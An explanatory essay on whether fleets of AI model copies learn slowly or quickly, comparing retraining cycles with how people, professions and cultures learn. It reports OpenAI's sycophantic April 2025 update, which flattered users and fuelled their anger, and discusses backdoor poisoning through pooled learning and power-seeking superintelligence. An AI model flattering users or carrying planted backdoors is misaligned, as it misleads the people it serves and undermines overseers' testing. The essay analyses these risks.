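# Do months-long retraining cycles make AI fleets slow or fast learners?

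## Fleets of AI models, retraining cycles and two meanings of fast learning

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT runs as many copies at once, each working for a different person. The copies of one model running at a given moment form a fleet. Fleets can be very large. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week, spread over a handful of models.

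A model does not normally change as its copies work. The developer has to retrain it, which may happen hours or months later. A user who corrects a model today and sees the same mistake tomorrow can reasonably call the fleet a slow learner. But one update can carry the lessons of a day's conversations across the whole fleet to every copy, so the fleet can also reasonably be called a fast learner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made both points in one essay. He wrote that today's models lose what they learned in a session, but that models able to learn on the job could merge what all their copies learned.

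### Weights, copies and sessions

A language model is a network of simple units, called artificial neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one neuron affects another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them bit by bit until the network responds usefully. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that what the model knows at any moment amounts to a snapshot of its weights.

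A copy of the model is that snapshot file loaded onto a computer. In April 2024 some users complained that Claude 3, a model made by Anthropic, had got worse since its launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same static file, and that nothing altered it once loaded (quoted in Willison, 2024). By September 2025 the hardware was more mixed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three families of chips serving Claude to millions of users, with strict equivalence standards meant to give everyone the same quality of response.

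Copies of a model with identical weights can still behave differently, because each copy receives different text and the software around the weights can change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure for picking each next word) as possible causes of small differences that users may notice even when the weights have not changed.

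A model does adapt within a session, because it bases each response on everything the user has written so far, including corrections. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Patel describes writing an essay with a model, paragraph by paragraph. The early suggestions were bad, but they became good after Patel rewrote a paragraph and showed the model the result. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned. Some products reduce this loss by keeping notes on past chats in a database that the model can consult, but the notes aren't stored in the weights.

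There are three obstacles to updating a model's weights slightly after every conversation. First, new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Second, some users are malicious, and as Transformer points out, they could easily turn a model racist if it updated on each piece of feedback. Third, an updated model has to be checked again. *In-Cell Learning*, a 2026 paper on updating released models, argues that the biggest drawback in practice is lost certification, more than computing time. It lists what a released model accumulates: a benchmark report, a red-team review (in which testers try to make the model misbehave), integration tests and, increasingly, an external sign-off. Each of these applies to one exact set of weights, so once the weights change, the documents strictly speaking describe a different model.

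### One retraining cycle, step by step

A retraining cycle is one round of collecting data, changing the weights, testing the result and putting it into use.

A retraining cycle starts with collecting data, and this collection is less complete than the size of a fleet suggests. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to train on chats and coding sessions from its consumer plans if the user agrees, and to keep that data for up to five years. The policy excludes sessions under the company's commercial terms, which cover businesses, governments and software that calls the model directly. Much of what a fleet encounters at work therefore never enters the cycle this way.

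Before transcripts can be used to improve a model, something also has to mark which responses were good. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described its process in unusual detail after an April 2025 update went wrong. The company says it first trains a model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that ChatGPT users press.

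Developers can update a model without retraining it from scratch. Transformer's article overstates the work involved when it describes developers retraining a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) took existing models and continued training them on text that had appeared after their original cutoff date. Its results on forgetting were more encouraging than those of earlier research, partly because new web text overlaps so much with old.

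OpenAI then tested the candidate model on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and chat, had experienced staff talk to it, and checked it for safety. It then ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, with a small number of users. The results of the fixed tests looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

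OpenAI released the new model over two days, April 24 and 25. The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so the thumbs data was probably only part of the cause. Still, the episode shows a complete cycle, from users clicking a button under a chat window to changed behaviour for everyone who used the model.

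### Named releases and quiet updates

The model was called GPT-4o before, during and after the April update. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, and did not proactively announce the April one because it expected the change to be subtle.

A named release, such as GPT-5, gets publicity and often published safety documentation, while an update under an existing name may get only a short notice or none. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates to GPT-5.3 Instant within a fortnight in March 2026, and OpenAI tied the first directly to user feedback. In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat but not in its Work and Codex products, so one name covered two versions of the model. For software developers, Anthropic instead ties each model ID to one fixed set of weights and gives a changed version a new ID.

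So counting model names gives too few learning cycles, and counting every notice gives too many, since some notices involve no retraining. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation.

### Cycle time and throughput

"Fast learning" can mean a short cycle time or a high throughput. Cycle time is how long it takes for something a model encounters in use to change the model that users get. Throughput is how much experience the whole fleet gathers per day.

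Computer engineers make the same distinction when moving data. A van full of hard disks is fast in terms of volume, since it can carry more data across a country overnight than many network lines could, but it is slow to deliver the first file, which does not arrive until morning.

Throughput turns into learning only through pooling, which combines what many copies encountered into one update that all copies receive. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) described an especially direct form of pooling. Thousands of identical digital agents look at thousands of different datasets and share what they learned by averaging. People cannot do this because each brain is wired differently, and Hinton calls education slow and painful by comparison. Pooling is less direct in the cycle that OpenAI described. The company gathers feedback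 in one place and trains one new model from it. Robotics researchers do much the same. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) builds on a system in which a fleet of robots sends its experience to a central learner and receives updated control software, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained a shared policy on the experience of up to 96 robots.

Cycle times differ widely between products. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the usual interval between central updates at weeks to months, but some coding products retrain every few hours. Anthropic says it starts developing its models 18 to 24 months before release, according to heise's *Opt-out required*.

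### The Monday error

Suppose a faulty new version of a popular software library comes out on a Monday, and a million copies of one model run into the same error in separate sessions. Every copy finds the fix within ten minutes. The sessions end, and on Tuesday the copies that meet the error have to find the fix again. The developer collects Monday's transcripts, and 90 days later it releases new weights that contain the lesson.

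An employee hits an error on Monday, works out the fix on Tuesday and remembers it, and by Wednesday the whole office knows the fix too.

The profession consists of a million programmers who hear of the fix by word of mouth. If one person knows it at the start and the number who know doubles every week, everyone knows after 20 weeks, because twenty doublings of one make slightly more than a million. On day 90, only about 7,400 programmers have heard of it, while every copy in the fleet gains a lasting grasp of the fix that none had before. But the result depends heavily on how many people know at the start. If a thousand programmers find the fix on their own at the outset, the whole profession knows it after ten weeks, almost three weeks before the fleet does.

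| Who must have the fix | People | Fleet | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | Day 1 | Day 90 | The employee |
| One workplace | Day 2 | Day 90 | The office |
| A million workers, one discoverer | Day 140 | Day 90 | The fleet |
| A million workers, a thousand discoverers | Day 70 | Day 90 | The profession |

The table measures only delay. If the error recurs in a million sessions a day, the fleet solves the same small problem 90 million times before it retains the solution. At ten minutes each, that is 15 million hours of work. The throughput is very high, but nearly all of the work is repetition.

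The comparison reverses if each copy meets a different error on Monday. An employee who masters one new error every working day gets through about 10,000 in a forty-year career, so the fleet would meet a hundred careers' worth in one day. A million programmers would meet just as many, but each would remember only their own and any that colleagues mentioned, whereas one update could in principle teach every copy about all of them. How much the model would actually learn from that update depends on how much experience it needs per lesson.

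If the error is instead in a tool that one company built for itself, the employee still has the fix on Tuesday, but the fleet may never get it. The company's sessions may fall under terms that exclude them from training, and a fix that helps one office is a poor use of weights that everybody uses.

The example also ignores a shortcut, which is to leave the weights alone and give the model a shared store of written rules. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated bank-service tasks, with four attempts at each. After each task the model wrote down a short rule, which any copy connected to the store could look up the next time. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.8% of attempts without the store and 39.7% with it, when each failure was followed by the verified solution. Because the model repeated the same tasks, the results overstate how well the method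 produces general learning, but they closely match the case of the Monday error. The method could cut the wait from three months to a day for a fix that fits in a sentence, but a skill that nobody can write down would still have to wait for retraining.

### Why the measure matters for safety

A long retraining cycle gives people time to test a model. While the weights stay fixed, testers can examine the same model that the public uses, and their findings apply until the next update. Much current safety practice relies on this. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi's warning that if models keep learning after release, safety tests done before release may no longer be valid.

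A different worry about pooling is that a bad lesson in the weights reaches every copy that gets the update. Bad habits among people spread from one person to the next, which gives others a chance to notice them on the way. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update with a bad lesson in two days. The correction went out the same way and took about 24 hours once OpenAI had begun to restore the old version.

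In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel questions the value of a check before release if the model changes every day based on millions of sessions, and suggests that monthly or quarterly inspections would fit better. Patel uses this to argue against fixing safety rules in law now, but that conclusion does not follow from the technical point alone. Patel also raises the possibility of deliberate poisoning. If a model merges what it learns from all its users, one of them could try to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw triggered by a chosen signal, in the version that everyone else receives.

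## The arguments for slow and for fast, and what each assumes

In essays from 2025 and 2026, Patel argued both that today's models learn too slowly to do most office jobs and that a fleet of models that could learn on the job might quickly become superhuman. These views are compatible because only the first assumes that a model's weights stay fixed while it is in use.

### Patel's argument that fleets learn slowly

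The argument runs through several essays and has four premises:

1. Most jobs require local knowledge, which is what a worker must know about one workplace, person or project and which is of little use elsewhere.
2. A model's weights do not change on the job, so the model cannot absorb local knowledge as an employee does.
3. Retraining the shared model does not solve this, because a lesson has to recur across a great many users before it reliably changes the weights.
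4. Notes handed from one session to the next do not solve it either, because reading about a skill cannot replace practising it.

If all four are true, a model that has worked for a firm for six months is hardly better at that firm's work than on its first day.

The claim about local knowledge comes partly from Patel's own business. He spent more than a hundred hours building small tools around language models for tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. He rated the results five out of ten and kept hiring people, because his editors improve as they learn what he and his audience like. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also recounts a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification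 is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel agrees that it could be done, but argues that the training would be specific to how one lab prepares its slides, and that the lab's next small task would need another round of training. He thinks an ordinary job involves a hundred such judgements a day.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed this in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He said that users of coding agents rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year, because it reads the company's code into its context and so gets what a new programmer might need six months to learn. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of most of what the job requires. If Patel is right, the less a workplace has written down, the more a model needs to learn on the job.

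In most products today, weights do not change on the job, but this is more a choice by developers than a technical limit. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that a developer could keep training a model on new user input, using the pipeline that already refines it after initial training. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, the obstacle is trusting a model that alters itself, and such learning is likely to start where volume is high and feedback is clear.

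Those are also the conditions under which many users teach the same lesson. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), observes that the models that already learn from live use, such as the code-completion model in the editor Cursor, pursue the same objective across millions of users. He has seen none that learns different things for different users, because a session that would teach a person a lot contains too little data to improve a model's weights.

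Giving each user a private version of the weights would be expensive too. A server is efficient only when it processes many requests with the same weights at once. Patel estimates that one well-known model needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently, and that a single user with private weights might need a hundred times as much computing per request. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and expects the first applications to be updates that a developer computes offline and shares among many users. Lessons that transfer between users are therefore cheaper to provide than local ones.

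There are intermediate options. Transformer describes low-rank adaptation, which adds a thin layer of trainable weights on top of a frozen model, and compares it to sticking notes in a cookbook. It works for small changes, but sticky notes can't turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. A law firm could also take a supplier's legal model, have it specialised further for one country, and then train it on the firm's own files. In February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that anyone who trains local lessons into the weights has to repeat the work every few months, when a better base model appears, or stay one model behind (quoted in *Perspectives on continual learning*, 2026).

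### Whether written notes can replace practice

Patel's best-known example is learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away after the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next beginner. In a later version, Patel argues that even an endless line of beginners could never write a text that let the next one play well at the first attempt. On this view, a model that starts every session with the same weights and a file of notes is in the same position as each new beginner.

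Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), doubts the analogy because a model can consult millions of words of notes, and its teacher can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as needed. He is also confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. But a programmer would then have supplied the skill, and Patel's complaint was that his editors improve without anyone building them a tool. Mowshowitz has a better answer to Patel's smaller complaint that the coding agent Claude Code would undo a hard-won optimisation because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. He suggests writing the reason into the code as a comment, as human programmers do.

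*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) develops the case for notes into a full proposal. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, which stay in its context from then on, and longer documentation, which it can look up. In the essay's invented example, a model has room for a million tokens (word fragments) and needs half of that for the current task, leaving 500,000 for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it fills the space in 50 days. By then the developer has released a new model, which inherits the memories, compresses them and carries on. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

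Under this proposal, notes carry facts about one deployment, and any gain in general ability comes from the next model. The weights therefore don't need to learn between releases, and a firm's private information never has to enter a training run. According to the essay, today's notes are poor because good ones are hard to write and models haven't been smart enough to write them well. It suggests that notes might improve if training rewarded a model for how well a fresh copy performs with the notes that model wrote, but this is untested.

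The main objection is that a model cannot learn some things from notes in its context. One commenter on the essay observed that a model can learn the rules of chess this way, but not how to play like the best humans. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a reason in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He describes a model whose training data contained no linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that deals with matrices. Byrnes predicts that if someone put several textbooks on the subject into its context and asked questions that went beyond them, the model would fail. To produce each word, a model passes its text through a fixed number of layers. Eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who has not grasped matrix multiplication, and Byrnes thinks too many new concepts build on one another for the model to work them all out in one pass. Since the weights are the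 same for the next word, the model has to start again from the first concept. A student's brain would change over some weeks with the same books, until she could understand them.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that a model can write an explanation for itself and then read it, so each written step adds to what the next pass can achieve. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is only more textbook material. They agreed that current models would fail the test, which nobody had run, but disagreed about whether further training would change that. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), a conference paper on combining both kinds of learning, takes the middle position that learning in context is quick and needs little compute but typically cannot match the gains from changing the weights. Notes therefore look useful for preserving facts but poor for building deep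 skills. How much that limits a fleet depends on how much of a job requires skills the model doesn't already have.

### Whether models need to learn as people do

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, accepts that models don't learn like employees but doesn't think it matters. In August 2025 he argued on Interconnects that AI doesn't have to copy human learning, just as engineers no longer copy birds to build aircraft, and that developers can get something indistinguishable from human learning just by continuing to scale their systems. He calls the problem Patel describes "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Lambert says hardly anyone has gathered all the material relevant to their job and given it to a model. Everything he had published on Interconnects came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which would already fit into some models' contexts, though he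 had not tried it. He expected models to handle such material better in 2026 and to show something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

Lambert's reply is convincing for knowledge that is written down or could easily be recorded. It is less convincing for the editor's sense of what an audience enjoys, which nobody has recorded and the editor may be unable to describe.

In a related argument, Amodei told Patel that training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and that a million tokens of context can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought the two together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Patel objected that models seem to get worse as their contexts fill up, and that six months of work would need contexts ten or a hundred times longer. Amodei regarded this as an engineering problem.

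Amodei also expects models to learn on the job eventually. In mid-2025 he said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seems, and in February 2026 he saw a good chance of a solution within one or two years. His colleague Sholto Douglas said in December 2025 that a satisfying solution would probably come in 2026. Both work for a company that sells these models, and neither described the evidence in detail. *Perspectives on continual learning* collects answers from nine safety researchers, who were less sure. Of the seven who estimated the chance of widespread continually learning agents within three years, five put it below 50%. Answers to each forecasting question differed by up to 70 percentage points.

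### Skeptics who stress the wait

Other critics worry more about delay than about local knowledge. *The Changing Shape of AI Systems* (Bochman, 2026) summarises an April 2026 talk whose speaker pointed out that a deployed model usually stays frozen for months. A customer-support agent may log a failure today and repeat it tomorrow. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding model, trained in January, that has no information about software libraries released in March and repeats a mistake after a hundred corrections. The startup Noeri, quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter, complains that most AI stays frozen "while the world it serves keeps moving".

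A shorter retraining cycle would resolve most of these complaints. If a developer retrained the model every night, it would learn about the March libraries in March. Patel's complaint would remain, because nightly retraining on everyone's sessions wouldn't teach the model how one lab prepares its slides.

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed go further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation suited to its part of the world, and it has to change when the agent's surroundings do, however much the agent was trained in advance. Sutton finds the term "continual learning" odd because he thinks all learning is continual. He and Javed have long experience in the field, but they also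 have an interest in the argument because they have founded a company to build agents that learn this way. Sutton also expects people to copy a trained robot and let the copy keep learning, and the argument for fast learning starts from this ability to copy.

### Hinton's argument that fleets learn fast

Hinton's argument also has four premises:

1. Digital software is separate from the machine it runs on, so many computers can run exactly the same model.
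2. Each copy can study different data at the same time.
3. The copies can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.
4. People cannot do this, so a student has to learn slowly by imitating a teacher.

Hinton concludes that digital systems are probably far better than biological ones at acquiring knowledge. He says weight-sharing is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn "thousands of times more than any one person".

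Suppose two copies share a weight of 0.50 and each studies different data. Training on its own data would raise the weight by 0.04 in one copy and lower it by 0.02 in the other. Averaging these changes gives a rise of 0.01, so both copies move to 0.51. They are identical again and can repeat the step with new data. With thousands of copies, each step uses thousands of sets of data in about the time one copy would take to process one set.

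This argument has two limits when applied to a fleet at work. Hinton's examples learned this way during training, in a data center, from data that their developers had prepared. Copies that answer users do not compute changes to their weights, so the argument shows what a fleet could do if its developer arranged it. Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If only one copy in a thousand meets a fact, and the other copies' data do not affect the relevant weight, the average change is a thousandth of what that copy alone would have made. A developer can compensate by repeating the rare example, but must first know which example to repeat. Patel's point that a lesson must recur across many users reflects the same difficulty.

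### What happens if copies can learn at work

Patel combines the two arguments. If a model could learn on the job as a person does, its copies would take up every kind of work at once and merge what they learned, so one model would in effect be learning every job in the world. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In the more familiar version, AI systems design smarter successors. Patel's version would need only wide use, with no further improvement in algorithms, once models could learn on the job, an ability he says today's models lack. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032.

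Patel borrows a picture of the process from the researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents go out and work, then bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind" that absorbs it in batches. In his 2026 essay, Patel sketches how this might look by the end of 2027. A model works alongside a user for a week, and the user then approves or rejects the result. If the user approves, the developer trains the base model, which has not seen that week's work, to make the same predictions as the copy that has. Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation. It moves knowledge from a session's context into the weights without training the model to memorise the transcript.

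Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a similar picture in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He wants to build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error after release. When Patel asked whether merging the experience of many such learners would cause an explosion, Sutskever was more cautious, saying that very rapid economic growth was possible but its pace was hard to predict, because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds.

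### Diminishing returns and slow practice

Patel himself gives one reason pooling might help less than expected. In his December 2025 essay, he supposes that the first thousand copies working as consultants each learn a great deal, the next thousand learn less, and the millionth is unlikely to see anything important that all the others missed.

The returns from adding copies fall more slowly when a job contains more rare problems. If a problem turns up in one assignment out of a thousand, and a thousand copies each complete one assignment, the chance that at least one copy meets it is 63%. With ten thousand copies the chance is above 99.99%, and more copies add almost nothing. But if a problem turns up once in ten million assignments, even a million copies have only about a 10% chance of meeting it. This calculation assumes that one encounter is enough to learn from. If a model needs hundreds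 of examples of each problem, as estimates of its sample efficiency suggest, extra copies are still useful after the first encounter.

Patel used the point to argue that no company would pull far ahead. In his later essay on continual learning, he leans toward the opposite view. He expects the benefits of being ahead to accelerate, because the best model attracts the most demanding work and so learns the most.

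Reed (2026) gives a different reason for delay in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He argues that people and machines get good at most things only by practice, and that AI companies lack the data to let their models practise. He therefore rejects the idea that once AI systems automate AI research, they will soon become superhuman at everything without leaving the data center. Code is the work itself, but the written record of most other tasks consists of descriptions and advice. Training on that record is like training a chess program on commentary with no games. Better sample efficiency can't help where the relevant data don't exist. Reed thinks simulation can't help either, because much depends on what customers, voters or opponents will do, and that can be learned only by observing them. A system trained in isolation would get better at its tests but only appear to get better at the work. The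 title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Reed's argument rests mostly on analogies, and he warns readers that he makes his claims flippantly. If he is right, though, many skills can be learned only through use in the real world, which makes a fleet's experience very valuable but limits how quickly the fleet can gain it. Patel gives the examples of winning court cases and building a business, where the outcome may take years and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed. A million copies could handle a million lawsuits at once, but the first verdicts would come no sooner than they do for a single lawyer.

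### What each side infers about danger

Hinton moves directly from fast learning to loss of control. He thinks people probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted power, so he considers the most urgent research question to be how to ensure that it never wants power.

Reed finds slow learning somewhat reassuring. If AI has to acquire most skills through use in the economy, the rest of the world will have warning, and policies that concentrate on secret use inside AI companies may be misdirected. Reed also thinks that those who hold data on real work, including governments, have more bargaining power than they realise. But he exempts coding from the argument, so the reassurance does not extend to harms that need little besides coding skill, such as cyberattacks.

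Patel worries that daily updates would blur the line between testing a model and releasing it. Chan (2025), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, likewise warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a single static model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that an operator can delete a harmful document from a model's external memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This is a reason to use written notes even where models learn less from them.

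Learning from use would also give companies a reason to release models sooner. According to Patel, Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned continually, a rival with a slightly worse model could spend those four months gathering experience. Lambert doubts that models need to learn like people and is uneasy about them doing so, because a company's system would then be training itself on its users.

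### The assumptions to test

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the learner. Patel, as an employer, watches one copy and sees no progress from week to week, while Hinton looks at all the copies together. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the employer benefits from what the copies learn collectively only if lessons from other users transfer to the employer's own work.

Pooling also needs usable feedback on which sessions went well. A commenter on Patel's June 2025 essay argued that reinforcement learning could resemble human learning on the job. Current models fall short in degree, the commenter wrote, because they judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but both shortcomings were shrinking.

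Even with good feedback, more experience may not make up for fewer updates. A saxophonist adjusts after every note, and each correction exposes the next fault. Suppose a skill has ten stages, and a learner can discover the mistakes in each stage only after fixing those in the previous one. A fleet that updates four times a year, and learns nothing between updates, would need two and a half years to learn the skill, however many copies it had. But if the lessons are independent, a single large update could teach them all.

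Finally, developers have to train on data from their customers' use of the models, and many businesses will not let them. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who agree and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse.

| Assumption | The case for slow | The case for fast | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the learner | One copy working for one employer | All copies, across updates | Compare a fleet with a profession as well as with one worker |
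| Whether lessons transfer between users | Rarely, because jobs depend on local knowledge | Often, because many users face the same problems | Train on some users' sessions and measure the benefit to others |
| Whether usable feedback exists | Results come late or are hard to interpret | Corrections, ratings and test results are clear enough | See whether models trained on users' reactions improve |
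| Whether experience can replace cycles | No, because skills build on one another | Yes, because one update can hold many separate lessons | Keep the amount of experience fixed and vary the number of updates |
| Whether developers train on use at all | Only on a small part of it | Widely and routinely | Examine data policies and what developers report about updates |

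## The historical record of how fast people and cultures learn

People learn on at least three timescales. One person learns a job in days to months. A new practice takes years or decades to spread through a profession or a country. Over generations, a culture builds up knowledge that none of its members could have worked out alone. A fleet that retrains every three months seems slow compared with a person learning a job and fast compared with the other two kinds of learning, but the figures for those two are easy to misread.

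### Workers, professions and countries

The time a person takes to learn a job varies so much between jobs that an average would mean little. Amodei's figure of six months for a new programmer to learn a company's code is an informed guess. Reaching the frontier of a whole field takes far longer. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of mathematics, where students typically learn nothing developed after 1900 unless they take a doctorate.

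For countries, economists measure the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years, but the lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. After a technology arrives, it still has to spread within the country. Vietnam had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980, and developing economies on average use a technology about half as intensively as rich ones.

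Much of this delay has little to do with learning. Cars needed roads, filling stations and repair shops, and somebody had to pay for them. The lags therefore overstate how long people took to understand the technology.

Medicine gives a better measure of how fast a profession learns, because doctors can often change a treatment without building anything. The best-known figure is that research takes 17 years to reach patients. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) traces it to a paper from 2000. That paper got 17 years by averaging several older studies that defined "reaching practice" in different ways. Its own analysis covered nine clinical areas, where use of a new finding grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, half of eligible practice changes after 15.6 years. A finding takes 6.3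 of those years to get into reviews and textbooks, and another 9.3 to get from there into practice.

The 17-year estimate of the delay between publishing research and using it in practice is misleadingly precise. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found 23 papers that quantified such delays, but few of them measured the same thing. Still, a profession clearly can take more than a decade to act on published research.

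A fleet could shorten both stages, because a developer can train on a study soon after it appears and an update changes every copy at once. But some of the human delay is useful. Thomson and colleagues note that doctors adopted new evidence unusually fast during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that some people also adopted unproven cures such as ivermectin.

### Perreault's comparison of tools and animals

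The third clock is the hardest to measure, because few records cover many generations and those that do consist mostly of objects. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, used such objects to test the common belief that culture changes faster than biology. He compared 573 rates of change in human technologies with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The technological rates came from the archaeological literature and tracked features such as the length of stone points, the thickness of pots and the depth of houses.

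Perreault compared rates of change in pots and finches using a unit called the darwin. A rate in darwins is the change in the natural logarithm of average size, divided by the time elapsed in millions of years. If arrowheads grow from 50 to 55 millimetres in a century, the logarithm rises by 0.095, and dividing by 0.0001 million years gives about 950 darwins. Because the unit measures proportional change, rates can be compared between objects as different in size as a bead and a longhouse.

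The raw averages were 4,709 darwins for technologies and 3,187 for animals. These are hard to compare, because archaeologists and biologists measure over different lengths of time. Perreault therefore fitted a line for each group that relates the rate to the interval, with an allowance for the fact that many rates came from the same study. The lines give typical rates for any interval:

| Interval | Technologies | Animal bodies |
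|---|---|---|
| One year | 21,989 darwins (2.2% change) | 14,707 darwins (1.4% change) |
| 1,000 years | 349 darwins (42% change) | 61 darwins (6% change) |

Technologies change about one and a half times as fast as animals over a year and almost six times as fast over a millennium.

Perreault also calculated change per generation, assuming 20 years for a human generation, and culture again changed faster over every interval. But a generation is a poor guide to how often a culture updates. People pass on genes only when they have children, whereas they pass on useful ideas throughout those 20 years, including to friends, colleagues and strangers of their own age. Dividing 20 years by a 90-day retraining cycle therefore overstates a fleet's advantage when it suggests that the fleet gets about 80 updates for each one that humanity gets.

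The data also have gaps. When a style of pottery changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters had a new idea or new people moved in. Perreault used only cases where the population appeared continuous, so he probably missed some of the fastest cultural change. The size of a pot is also weak evidence of how much its maker knew.

Later work on modern culture found a smaller difference. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* reports that the biologist Armand Leroi and colleagues tracked 17,094 hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 medical articles, each over about half a century. All four changed at roughly the pace of Darwin's finches and three other well-studied animals. Those animals are among the fastest-evolving known, which may partly explain the disagreement with Perreault. Leroi attributes the slow pace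 to people's liking for what is familiar, so that "the songs change but the music kind of stays the same".

### Why short intervals make change look fast

A second result in Perreault's table matters more for comparisons with AI. Technologies change at 21,989 darwins when measured over a year and at 349 when measured over a thousand years, so the same kind of process appears 63 times faster over the shorter interval.

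Perreault gives two reasons why measured rates of change are lower over longer periods. First, reversals cancel out. If potters make their walls thicker for ten years and thinner for the next ten, a measurement over the whole twenty shows no change. Second, size has practical limits. A stone point can only get so long before it stops being useful, so dividing its total change by a longer time gives a lower rate.

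A third reason is measurement error. If an archaeologist misjudges the thickness of a pot by 1%, the error alone produces a rate of about 10,000 darwins over one year, but only 10 over a thousand years. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that such errors explain most of the pattern in biology. In five biological datasets, they randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals, which destroyed any real link between the two, yet the pattern hardly changed. In their largest dataset, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation, and curves fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% on average.

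They did not test tools or pottery, where error probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. If it did, the measured change would be about the same over any interval. In Perreault's figures, an interval a thousand times as long goes with about 16 times as much change, so some real change does accumulate.

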